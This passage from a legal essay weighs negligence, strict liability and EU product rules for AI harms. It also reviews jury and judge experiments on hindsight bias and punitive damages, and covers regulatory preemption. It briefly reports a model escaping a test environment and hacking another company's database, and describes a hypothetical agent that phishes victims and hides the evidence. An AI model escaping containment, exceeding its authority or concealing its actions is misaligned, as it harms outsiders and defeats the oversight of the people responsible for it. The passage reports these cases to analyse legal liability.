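Developers also run new models internally, for testing and other work. In 2024, Van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a case in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. Ramakrishnan reports a similar event in July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a contained test environment and hacked another company's database. A developer would now struggle to argue that such an escape was unforeseeable.

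The burden is the cost of isolating the model, limiting what it can reach, watching it and waiting for the results. The probability is easier to estimate than in the other two decisions, because the developer controls the model and can count escapes and near misses. Suppose a model escapes once in 10,000 runs, the developer makes 100,000 runs a year, and an escape does $500,000 of damage on average. The expected loss is $5 million a year. Better containment that stops nine escapes in ten would prevent $4.5 million of that loss, and the developer must pay for the containment if it costs less than $4.5 million a year.

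A short record is weak evidence, however. After 300 runs without an escape, a company can be 95 percent confident only that the escape rate is below about 1 percent. An average based on small incidents also leaves out the worst case, which may account for most of the expected loss.

In an ordinary negligence case the claimant has to prove that the developer should have done more, so the developer tends to benefit when nobody can estimate the probability of harm. Ramakrishnan would ease this burden by letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when the model plainly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. That would not help someone harmed by a stolen model that worked as its designers intended. A statutory duty like the one in *Edwards* would help more, because the developer would have to prove that the cost of the precaution it left out was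 grossly disproportionate to the risk.

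## Strict liability and defective products

In the factory example, negligence law did not require the $30,000 backup tank, and the victims bore the remaining $20,000 of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, the factory would have to pay for that harm however careful it had been. It would still not install the tank, which would reduce its damages by only $5,000, so the danger would stay the same. The factory would close only if it earned less than $20,000 a year after its other expenses.

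Courts impose strict liability mainly on abnormally dangerous activities and on the sellers of defective products. The law professor Gabriel Weil gives two examples of abnormal danger in *Your AI Breaks It?*. In one, rubble from nearby blasting hits a person, and in the other, a neighbour's pet tiger bites off someone's hand. Both victims can claim compensation even if the blaster and the tiger's owner took reasonable precautions.

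### From a reservoir to a tank car

Strict liability began with *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). In 1860, water from John Rylands's new reservoir in Lancashire burst through disused shafts beneath it and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The contractors who built the reservoir had been careless, but Rylands had not. The House of Lords still held him liable, though no judge held that he should not have built the reservoir. The Lords approved Justice Blackburn's rule that anyone who collects something on his land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

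American courts turned the rule into a broader one about activities. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, sets out the six factors that the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* tells judges to consider:

1. whether the activity carries a high risk of some harm;
2. whether the harm is likely to be great;
3. whether reasonable care could eliminate the risk;
4. how common the activity is;
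5. whether it suits the place where it happens;
6. whether its danger outweighs its value to the community.

Judges weigh these factors together. The *Restatement (Third)* keeps only two conditions: the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Posner explained the purpose of strict liability and refused to impose it on a chemical manufacturer. A rail tank car loaded with 20,000 gallons of the manufacturer's acrylonitrile, which is toxic and flammable, had leaked at a yard near Chicago. The yard's operator spent about $981,000 on decontamination and sued. Posner reasoned that negligence law could deal with such a leak, because the chemical had not eaten through the tank and somebody had probably failed to maintain or check an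 outlet. Sending such cargo around cities might also have caused more accidents, since the journeys would have been longer and perhaps on worse track.

Strict liability is useful, on his account, when more care would not prevent an accident, because it gives the defendant a reason to consider "relocating, changing, or reducing" the activity. His model case was *Guille v. Swan* (1822), in which a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden and a crowd trampled the crops while running to help him. The balloonist could not steer, so more care would not have prevented the damage, but the court still made him pay for it.

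A court can order such a payment without finding the risk unacceptable. The balloonist may fly again if he thinks the flight is worth paying for another damaged garden. Strict liability therefore sets no limit on how much risk a defendant may impose, as long as it is willing and able to pay for the harm.

### Two tests for a defective design

The seller of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness, but courts must define "defective", and to do that they must again decide how much danger is acceptable. The easy cases are manufacturing defects, such as one badly made bottle that explodes. Every copy of an AI model is the same, so a claimant will usually have to argue that the design is defective.

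Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's risks against its benefits. The *Restatement (Third)* requires the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, with a narrow exception for very dangerous products of little value. California lets claimants use either test if ordinary experience gives consumers an expectation about the product's safety. The state's jury instruction on risk-utility, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, requires the manufacturer to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. The factors it lists include the feasibility and cost of a safer design.

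Suppose a health chatbot answers ten million questions a year about doses of medicine. One answer in a million is so wrong that it kills the user, so ten people die each year, while the correct answers save 40 lives. The only way the developer knows to prevent the deaths is to make the chatbot refuse all such questions. Ordinary users do not expect a health chatbot to recommend a lethal dose, so the design fails the consumer-expectations test. It passes the risk-utility test because refusing every question would save ten people but lose 40.

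The two tests can also give the reverse results. Suppose the chatbot displays a prominent notice that it often invents doses, and a $1 million check against a drug database would prevent nine of the ten deaths. The developer may win under the consumer expectations test, because users who have read the notice have little reason to expect accurate doses. It would lose under the risk-utility test, because the check costs only about $111,000 for each life it saves.

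Neither test was designed for cases in which a product's user attacks a stranger. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued the makers of the fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their design claim because, as Ramakrishnan recounts, they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack would face the same difficulty, since the model did what its user wanted. Ramakrishnan also doubts that "alternative design" describes what goes wrong in many AI cases. Developers find a model's weights through automated trial and error rather than designing them. And if staff fail to review conversations that a monitoring system has flagged, the fault lies in their work, not in the product.

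American courts have not settled whether software is a product. A Missouri appeals court said in 2025 that the Lyft app was a product, while a California trial court said in 2023 that social media platforms were not. A federal trial judge in Florida has let a product claim over a chatbot go ahead.

### Is frontier AI abnormally dangerous?

Henson argues that some uses of AI already meet the six-factor test. Her example is a widely used tool for selecting patients for extra care, which favoured white patients over Black ones. The example is weak under Posner's reasoning, because negligence law is enough if a more careful designer could have removed the bias. Henson would also drop the factors about common use and location, which suggests that the existing test does not fit AI well.

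Frontier models are a better candidate for strict liability, because their developers cannot reliably predict what they will do. Training them is not yet common, although using them is. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would weaken the claim that training them is unusual. He also points out that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of dangerous things strictly liable for what buyers do with them. The standard example is gun sales, where the danger comes from misuse of the gun rather than the sale.

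A legislature could avoid these obstacles by naming the capabilities that trigger strict liability, but it would have to decide which ones qualify. An AI that can attack a power grid on its own seems abnormally dangerous. Ramakrishnan asks whether the same is true of an AI that finds flaws in sophisticated code, or one that finds flaws in simple code. He thinks the only sensible way to decide is to compare risks and benefits, which negligence law already does.

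### Does negligence law overlook the decision to release?

Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that courts consider too narrow a set of questions. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth its risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to ask similarly whether an AI company used well-established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built the system at all.

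Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He adds that social custom does not excuse releasing a dangerous model the way it excuses a driver for taking the scenic route.

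He is right that the law allows such a claim. But a drug too harmful for anyone to take is an extreme case, and most AI models will be useful to somebody. A jury could hold a company liable for a plainly reckless release, but it is much less likely to decide that a company should have served half as many customers or run fewer copies of an agent. Strict liability would affect those choices too.

In an earlier article, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues that negligence law rewards only the adoption of known precautions, while strict liability also rewards the search for new ones. Judge Hand required more of tugboat owners than industry custom did, but the radios he expected them to carry already existed. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe, so Weil's argument applies more strongly to AI than to most technologies.

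### Would strict liability suppress outside benefits?

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes, even though it captures only part of the benefit. Suppose a release would earn the developer $50 million and cause outsiders $80 million of expected harm that no precaution could prevent. Under strict liability, the developer would expect to lose $30 million on the release, however much it benefited others.

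| Benefit to outsiders | Total benefit | Is the release worthwhile? | Under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $60 million | No | No release | Release, unless a court would call it careless |
| $100 million | $150 million | Yes | No release | Release |

Weil's argument is right about the top row, and Ramakrishnan's is right about the bottom row. The choice between them depends partly on the size of frontier AI's outside benefits, which nobody has measured.

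Weil would pay for those benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes, which would let the developer in the bottom row go ahead. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy does not change what a model will do for a particular user. Suppose a request for computer code earns the developer one cent, is worth 50 cents to the user and carries five cents of expected harm to strangers. Even if the developer has received a large grant, it will make the model refuse if it must pay for the harm. A subsidy precise enough to correct this would be very hard to run.

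That objection is weaker if the developer can charge more. A user who gains 50 cents from an answer would pay six cents for it, so the benefit is "outside" only because flat subscriptions and free services do not charge for each reply. The objection is stronger for benefits that developers cannot charge for, such as safety research by academics who download a free model.

### Is carelessness too hard to prove?

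Weil describes a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities through phishing emails and hides the evidence. The user has done nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that would have stopped the agent. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make the developer liable for conduct by the agent that would be a tort if a human did it, provided that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. AI Frontiers objected that a developer could then be liable despite taking considerable care, but the bill is intended to impose liability in such cases.

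Henson adds that AI's unpredictability makes it hard to establish what a developer should have foreseen. The same difficulty affects her own proposal, because the *Restatement (Third)* also requires a foreseeable risk for strict liability. A claimant could meet this requirement by showing that some kind of serious harm was foreseeable, without showing that the way it happened was foreseeable, but the same evidence would help in a negligence case.

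When a chatbot harms its own user, carelessness may be easier to prove than Weil and Henson suppose. Families suing OpenAI have made the specific but unproven allegation that it squeezed months of planned safety tests into a week. The phishing victims have a harder case, and strict liability would help them most.

Under strict liability, plaintiffs would still have to prove causation. If an attacker uses a downloaded model, the victim may be unable to show which model it was, because the developer has no record of its use. Ramakrishnan warns that this difficulty rewards developers for publishing weights. In a negligence case, a court would at least count the riskier form of release against them, but under strict liability they would have no reason to care how a court views that choice.

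### Disasters a developer cannot pay for

Strict liability makes a defendant bear the full expected cost of a risk only if the defendant can pay for the damage. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of damage. If the chance of that disaster is 1 percent, the expected damage is $2 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $50 million because it cannot lose more than its $5 billion.

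| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Developer's total cost if liable | Developer's total cost if the court finds it careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the weakest safeguards, at a total cost of $60 million. Under negligence, it will instead spend $50 million on the middle level of safeguards if courts accept that level as reasonable. By Ramakrishnan's figures, the incentive from negligence law is strong enough only for the middle level, although he concludes that it is significant for both of the better levels. If courts required the $200 million level, the developer would save $140 million by keeping the weakest safeguards and risking bankruptcy, even though the best safeguards would prevent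 $1.8 billion of expected damage for an extra $190 million.

Insurance could fill part of the gap. Henson proposes two layers of compulsory cover and a cap on liability, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Weil rejects the cap because regulators know how to make a reactor safe but not a very capable AI. He would instead require coverage that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and add punitive damages for near misses.

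### What product law leaves out

Product liability requires a sale or other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan lists cases that it would miss: an employee steals a model's weights, a spy intercepts a model on its way to a government laboratory, or a developer's internal model injures an outsider. It would almost certainly not cover a model published without a commercial motive either, though it might cover one that a company gives away to promote its other products. Negligence law can apply to all of these cases. In 2008, for instance, Florida's Supreme Court recognised that a laboratory holding anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use.

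This is a good reason not to rely on product law alone, but it does not count against strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which does not require a sale. A model that escapes from its developer's computers resembles the water in *Rylands* quite closely. A stolen model is different, at least in English law, because in *Rickards v Lothian* (1913) the Privy Council refused to apply the rule to a flood that a stranger had maliciously caused by blocking a basin and leaving the tap on.

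### The EU's new product rules

EU legislation has settled several points that American courts are still debating. The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes software a product, including AI systems, whether it comes on a device or over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release. Claimants do not have to propose a safer design, so the health chatbot with no known fix would probably be defective in Europe.

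The directive also helps claimants prove their case. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer does not disclose it, if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely for the court to presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

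However, a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product, unless national law removes this defence. AI developers could invoke it for behaviour that no known test would have revealed. Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property or loss of data. A company cannot use it to recover money lost in a cyberattack.

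The EU's new product liability directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. A model released before then stays under the 1985 rules unless someone substantially modifies it later. "Entering service" includes a company's first commercial use of a product it has not sold, so the directive may cover some internal uses in the EU that American product law does not.

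Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. Germany's cabinet approved its bill in December 2025, a year before the deadline. If a state is late, an injured person cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but national judges must interpret existing law to match it as far as they can.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people suing in negligence over AI. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Businesses harmed by AI, and individuals whose losses are purely financial, therefore still depend mainly on national fault law and ordinary rules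 of proof.

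## How jurors and judges weigh small risks: the experiments

Under both negligence law and the risk-utility test for defective designs, jurors and judges decide whether a precaution was worth taking, given what the defendant could have known at the time. But they already know that somebody got hurt. Researchers have tested whether they can set that knowledge aside, and how they react to a company that weighed lives against costs.

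### A flood judged before and after

Hindsight bias is the tendency, after an event has happened, to think it was more predictable than it was. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested it on 76 Stanford undergraduates, who watched slides and heard a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. For $100,000 a year, the city could keep an operator on duty all winter to raise the bridge if ice or loose boats threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million. The students heard in the recording that the operator was therefore worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10 percent.

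One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before the city had decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard nearly identical evidence at a trial, where the city had hired nobody, the river had flooded a bakery during the bridge's first winter, and the owner was suing. Of the 25 students at the hearing, 6 (24 percent) would have hired the operator. Of the 26 at the ordinary trial, 15 (58 percent) held the city liable for not hiring one. At a third session, the judge warned another 25 students about hindsight and advised them to imagine how events could have turned out differently. Of these, 14 (56 percent) held the city liable, almost the same share as at the ordinary trial.

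The students at the hearing read the evidence more accurately. The river had run dangerously high in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8 percent, and had never reached the level of the new bridge.

But *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, points out that an outcome can help to show how large the risk was beforehand. Suppose a student thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the yearly flood risk is 5 percent and a 30 percent chance that it is 20 percent. The average is 9.5 percent, which is too low to justify hiring the operator. A flood in the first winter should raise the student's average to 14.5 percent. This reasoning is sound, but it breaks the judge's instruction to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

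Jurors may also assume that anyone who causes an accident was careless, regardless of how likely the accident was. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* calls this outcome bias and distinguishes it from hindsight bias. The flood experiment cannot fully separate the two. Students who held the city liable put the yearly risk at 17.8 percent on average, close to the 15.9 percent given by students at the hearing who wanted an operator. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that some students may have decided on liability first and then picked a risk above 10 percent. The researchers also gave no instruction on the burden of proof, though one might have helped the city, and the students did not deliberate.

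### Do judges do better?

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgement, including hindsight bias, and found that all five significantly affected the judges' answers. To test for hindsight bias, they told the judges how an appeals court had ruled and asked which ruling they would have expected, so they did not test judgements of negligence directly. Oeberst and Goeckenjan (2016) did, and found hindsight bias in judges' assessments of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*.

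In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, the economist Kip Viscusi found that almost 500 people eligible for jury service misapplied the negligence rules, especially when the probability was low and the possible loss large. State judges had more accurate beliefs about risk and were less inclined to insist on eliminating it. But in *How Do Judges Think About Risk?*, he found that almost 100 judges also made systematic errors about unlikely events with large losses. A case over a catastrophe caused by AI would involve this kind of risk.

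### Punishing companies that put a price on life

Punitive damages are money that a court awards on top of compensation, to punish a defendant and deter others. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) describes two surveys, of 489 and 206 people eligible for jury service. Respondents read about a carmaker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system for $40 million, or $400 a car, but had not done so. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Each respondent read one version of the story and said whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

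| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer that the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

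Doing an analysis barely changed how many people wanted to punish the company, but it changed how much they awarded. (An abstract of Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, says that analysis also made punishment more frequent, but his 2015 account does not support this.) With each life valued at $3 million, the figure federal car regulators used then, the change would have cost $40 million and brought $30 million in benefits, so the Hand formula would not have required it. Yet the median award was ten times higher than against a company that had done no analysis.

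Viscusi suggests that the $3 million served as an anchor that jurors felt they had to exceed to make the company take safety more seriously. A judge might well reduce such an award. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. The $10 million award is 12.5 times the $800,000 compensation.

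The last two rows come from the second survey, in which about 103 people read each version. A gap as large as the one between 89 and 76 percent would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time, so the explanation probably helped. Viscusi (2002) found in *Punitive Damages* that model instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards did not help, because mock jurors could not or would not follow them.

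The 85 percent in the first row is weaker evidence of error than it looks. The company's decision was reasonable under the Hand formula only if a life was worth less than $4 million. At the $13 million that American agencies use today, ten lives are worth $130 million, and leaving out a $40 million precaution is negligent, though negligence alone does not normally justify punitive damages. Participants also knew that a court had already ordered the company to pay compensation, which suggested it was at fault. Neither point explains why the award rose from $1 million to $10 million, because both apply to every version.

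### What happens when mock jurors deliberate

Viscusi's participants read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear days of evidence and must agree on a verdict. Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, reviewed a book by Viscusi and four colleagues that included experiments with hundreds of deliberating mock juries. In those experiments, deliberation made punitive awards larger and less predictable, so surveys of individuals may understate how large and unpredictable jury awards are.

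In one of the group experiments, mock juries considered four real cases in which the courts had ultimately ruled out punitive damages, and 58 percent of the juries awarded them anyway. Feigenson thinks the experiments were sound but the book often claims more than they show. For example, a disagreement between a jury and an appeals court does not prove that the jury was wrong.

ExxonMobil helped to fund the book, and Exxon had helped to fund earlier work in which Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie argued that hindsight makes juries bad at setting punitive damages. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert wrote that their argument failed as a case for reform.

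### The Ford Pinto memorandum

The best-known real example is *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). In 1972 a car ran into the back of a Ford Pinto that had stopped on a freeway. The Pinto caught fire, killing the driver and badly injuring Richard Grimshaw, her 13-year-old passenger. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

Viscusi points out that Ford's memorandum about an $11 part concerned fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford prepared it in response to a safety rule that federal regulators were considering. It also covered more than the Pinto, since the total cost of $137.5 million, at $11 each, corresponds to 12.5 million vehicles, roughly a year's sales for the whole American market. In the popular version of the story, Ford calculated that it would be cheaper to let Pinto drivers burn than to fit the part. MacCoun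 repeats that version in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a reply to Viscusi.

The memorandum put the benefits at $49.6 million, including 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each. Viscusi says Ford took the $200,000 from typical court awards, though federal regulators had published almost the same figure in 1972. Whatever its source, the figure was far too low. The part would have been worth its cost if a life was worth more than about $690,000, and the $7 million that Viscusi cites from later research, in 2000 dollars, is about $1.8 million in 1973 dollars.

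None of this clears Ford, which weighed safety against its own profits in an internal document. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Stubblefield* (1984), a case over a death in a burning Mustang II, the court quoted the document's recommendation to postpone fuel-system safety measures until 1976, which would save $20.9 million. The jury awarded $8 million in punitive damages.

General Motors, like Ford, had set the value of a life too low. In 1973 one of its analysts valued each death at $200,000 and calculated that preventing every fuel fire was worth $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. Their lawyers said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car. Viscusi calculates that, at $7 million a life, moving it was worth $77 a car. The jury therefore punished General Motors for leaving the tank where it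 was, a decision that a sound analysis would have rejected. The evidence that jurors punish companies even when their analysis is sound comes mainly from surveys.

### Error or moral judgement?

In a 1990 case about an escalator's emergency stop button, Judge Frank Easterbrook explained why trials distort judgements about risk. The injured passenger appears in court "as a person, not a probability", but jurors do not see the people who would be hurt if the button were harder to find. Similarly, jurors who compare one death with a $400 repair leave out the other 99,999 cars that would have needed the same repair.

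Feigenson replies that punitive damages also exist to punish reprehensible conduct, which the book's economic standard leaves out. Many people would blame a company more for going ahead when it expected ten deaths than for going ahead without estimating the deaths. Many states likewise reserve punitive damages for malice or conscious disregard of danger. After a Georgia trial over a General Motors truck fire, jurors kept telling an interviewer that "they knew", referring to the company. On this view, a company's risk analysis increases the award because it is evidence that the company knew of the danger.

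That defence is persuasive where the company valued a life at $800,000. But a company that used $3 million showed more regard for the victims, and the median award against it was nearly three times as high, which anchoring explains better.

In *Corporate risk analysis*, Viscusi worries that companies will stop thinking systematically about safety. He later cites General Motors' faulty ignition switch, which caused at least 13 deaths. The company's 315-page report on the 2014 recall mentioned no economic study of the danger, and managers had told staff to avoid the word "defect". Viscusi blames the earlier verdicts, but he infers this from the order of events, and companies have other reasons to discourage candour. He proposes barring claimants from introducing a risk analysis that follows federal methods, unless it supported a safety measure that the company then left out.

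### When a doctor overrules an AI

Experiments on medical AI also suggest that ignoring a recorded warning increases the risk of liability. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 American adults a story about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. Accepting advice to give standard treatment reduced the doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to give unusual treatment did not provide similar protection.

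Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked mock jurors to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality. The jurors sided with the patient more often when an AI had spotted the abnormality than when the AI had missed it too. The study concerns professionals who use AI, so it provides little evidence of how jurors would judge the company that built the AI.

### Should an AI developer write down the odds?

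Suppose an AI developer's staff estimate that a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $5 million a year would halve that chance, preventing $500,000 of expected damage a year, so the developer can leave it out without being negligent. After a disaster, though, any juror who thought the chance had been above one in 1,000 would consider the safeguard worthwhile.

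A written estimate might persuade jurors that the risk had looked small beforehand, or that the company knew people could die and went ahead. The flood experiment cannot show which effect would be stronger, because the students did not see any estimate the city made before its decision.

Viscusi's surveys suggest that the explanation a developer records with its risk estimate affects how much jurors award. A researcher's memo that managers never answered would resemble the ignored engineer's analysis, which led to larger awards than no analysis. The developer would do better to record which safeguards it adopted because of its estimates and why it left out the one at issue. Even that might work less well than it did for the carmaker, which could say it had saved its customers money, because many victims of an AI catastrophe would never have been the developer's customers.

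The developer must also choose a dollar value for a human life. Using $13 million could raise the anchor for punitive damages, but using much less could lead the developer to omit a safeguard that negligence law requires.

A company also risks punishment if it doesn't write down a risk analysis. In the surveys, 85 percent of people wanted to punish the company that had done no analysis and had only thought there "might be some risk". An AI developer that has published a safety framework would find it even harder to claim that it didn't know about the risk. Without an estimate, it would also have little evidence that it had good reason to leave the safeguard out.

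## When obeying regulation protects a defendant: compliance and preemption

A company that obeyed every safety rule can still face a claim for damages. In its defense, it can argue that its compliance shows it took enough care or made a safe enough product, or it can argue preemption, meaning that federal law displaces the state law the claim is based on. A jury normally weighs compliance along with the other evidence, while preemption ends the claim even if the company was careless.

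### Compliance as evidence of care

American common law treats safety rules mainly as minimum standards. Complying with one is evidence of care, but not a full defence. Under section 16 of the *Restatement (Third)* on physical harm, a jury may find that someone who obeyed a statute was still negligent for not taking a further precaution, unless the law forbade that precaution. Breaking a safety statute without an excuse, however, is ordinarily negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of accident.

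The *Restatement* volume on product liability takes the same approach to defective designs and warnings. Its commentary allows a court to occasionally treat compliance as conclusive. For that, the standard should be recent, address the specific design or warning in dispute, and result from a thorough and expert regulatory process.

In *Dawson v. Chrysler* (1980), a New Jersey police officer was paralysed when his patrol car slid sideways into a steel pole, which tore through the car's body. Chrysler pointed out that the car met federal safety standards. The officer's experts proposed a continuous steel frame, which would have added about $300 and at least 200 pounds. Chrysler's experts said a stiffer car would be more dangerous in most collisions. The jury awarded about $2 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the verdict because the vehicle safety statute provided that compliance "does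 not exempt" anyone from common-law liability. The judges worried that the next jury might condemn a car for being too rigid. *Amendment Offered by Mr. Mast of Florida* proposed reversing that clause so that compliance would exempt manufacturers.

Supporters of a full defence argue that regulators, unlike jurors, consider everyone a product affects. Fathom, an AI policy group, adds that a jury may have to judge an AI company's tests and safeguards ten years after the company chose them. By then the field may have changed so much that developers can no longer learn from the verdict what care requires.

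Opponents reply that a standard can be old or weak, and that industry may have helped write it. The federal fuel-system rule for 1972 cars tested only frontal crashes, so a Ford Pinto could pass and still catch fire when another car hit it from behind. Both sides have a point, and the *Restatement* commentary suggests giving a regulator's judgement more weight when the regulator actually considered the precaution in dispute.

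Legislatures can also make compliance a full defence. From 1996 until a repeal took effect in 2024, Michigan barred most product liability claims over FDA-approved drugs.

### How federal law displaces a claim

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over conflicting state law. In *express* preemption, Congress writes a clause that forbids certain state requirements. In *implied* preemption, a court infers the conflict because Congress has taken over a whole field, because nobody could obey both laws, or because the state law would obstruct a federal purpose. Damages claims can count as state requirements, since a verdict that a company should have added a warning effectively requires it to add one. Many statutes, including the one in *Dawson*, also contain a savings clause, which preserves some state law.

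The defendant in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) relied on field preemption. Plutonium from the company's Oklahoma fuel plant had contaminated Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst there, and her apartment. She died in a car crash days later, and her father sued. The jury awarded $505,000 in compensatory damages and $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee objected that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety and that the company had mostly complied with the federal rules.

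The Supreme Court held, five to four, that federal law did not bar the punitive damages. Congress had barred the states from regulating nuclear safety, but when it passed the Price-Anderson Act, it had also assumed that accident victims could sue under state law. Justice White acknowledged the tension in letting a jury punish conduct that the state could not regulate, but concluded that Congress had chosen to tolerate it. The case later settled for $1.38 million.

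### Airbags and seat belts

*Geier v. American Honda* (2000) concerned the phased-in requirement that followed the 1983 airbag ruling. Alexis Geier hit a tree in a 1987 Honda that had seat belts but no airbag, and she argued that Honda should have installed one. The federal rule required automatic protection in only 10 percent of that year's cars and let manufacturers choose the device.

Five Justices held that federal law barred her claim, despite the savings clause. The Department of Transportation had deliberately sought to phase in several devices, to learn which worked best, hold down costs and avoid a public backlash. A duty to put airbags in every car would have defeated that plan.

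*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) resembled *Geier*, but the Court reached the opposite result. Thanh Williamson died in the middle row of a 1993 minivan, in a seat that had only a lap belt. The federal rule let manufacturers install either a lap belt or a lap-and-shoulder belt there. All eight Justices who took part let her family sue. The department had thought shoulder belts safer and had declined to require them mainly because of their cost. Justice Breyer, who also wrote *Geier*, reasoned that if such a judgement about cost were enough to block a claim, every federal minimum would become a maximum.

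A jury can therefore still find that a reasonable company would have taken a precaution that a regulator found not worth requiring. A decision not to regulate at all offers defendants even less protection. The Coast Guard had declined to require propeller guards on motorboats, but in *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002) the Court unanimously allowed a claim over a boat engine without a guard.

### Medical devices and drugs

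*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure limit on its label. The FDA had approved the device before it went on sale, through a type of review that takes about 1,200 hours on average, and Medtronic could not change the design without the agency's permission. When a device is subject to federal safety requirements, a federal statute forbids states to impose different ones. Eight Justices held that the statute barred the Riegels' claims.

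Justice Scalia stressed that the FDA weighs benefits against risks. The agency had approved a heart device for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived, because the alternatives were worse. But many devices reach the market after a review of about 20 hours because they resemble older ones. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed a design claim over one of these devices to proceed.

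The FDA also approves drugs and their labels, yet the manufacturer lost in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinician tried to inject an anti-nausea drug into a vein and it entered an artery. She argued that the label should have warned against that method of injection. Congress had written no preemption clause for prescription drugs, and FDA rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning before the agency approves the change. Six Justices therefore upheld the verdict for Levine. Wyeth could have avoided liability only with clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning.

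In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Supreme Court explained what counts as such evidence. More than 500 patients claimed that Merck had failed to warn them that its bone drug Fosamax could cause thigh fractures. The FDA had rejected a warning that Merck proposed, but it may have objected only to the proposal's reference to "stress fractures". The Court held that a manufacturer must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA replied that it would not approve such a warning, and that a judge, not a jury, decides whether the manufacturer has shown this.

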